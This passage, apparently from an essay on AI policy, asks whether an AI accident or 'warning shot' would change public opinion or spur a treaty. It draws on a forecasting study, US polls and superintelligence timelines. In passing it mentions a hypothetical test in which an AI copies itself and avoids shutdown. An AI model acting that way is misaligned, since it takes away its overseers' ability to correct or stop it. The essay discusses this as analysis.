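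*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that many people would explain a warning away. The institute had people who were worried about AI argue for weeks with skilled forecasters who were not, and the two sides still disagreed widely at the end. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, such as a test showing that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but expected even the best of these to reduce their disagreement only slightly. Much of the disagreement was about the longer term and how the world generally works, and one incident can't resolve that.

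The public could also draw a different lesson from an AI accident than the one campaigners intend. In September, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own. After an accident, voters in the first group might demand prosecutions and tighter security at AI companies, neither of which requires a treaty.

The argument that a warning could come too late depends on which forecast is right. ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If it does, a shock in 2028 would leave at most two years, less time than it took to get the Montreal Protocol signed. If the researchers' forecast of 2047 is closer, governments could fail to act on several warnings and still have time. But that forecast is now three years old, and the previous one shifted by 13 years in a single year.

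There is better evidence for the fear that a shock could speed up the race. In the America's New Majority Project poll, merely mentioning China made the fast option more popular, and an American politician would certainly mention China after a startling Chinese model. Respondents in *Beyond Killer Robots* who saw more risk in AI also wanted more of it in their armies. Still, two thirds of the Americans in the first poll did not choose the fastest development even after considering the Chinese threat. A president who responded to a warning shot with a crash programme would have to persuade most voters to support it or proceed without their support.
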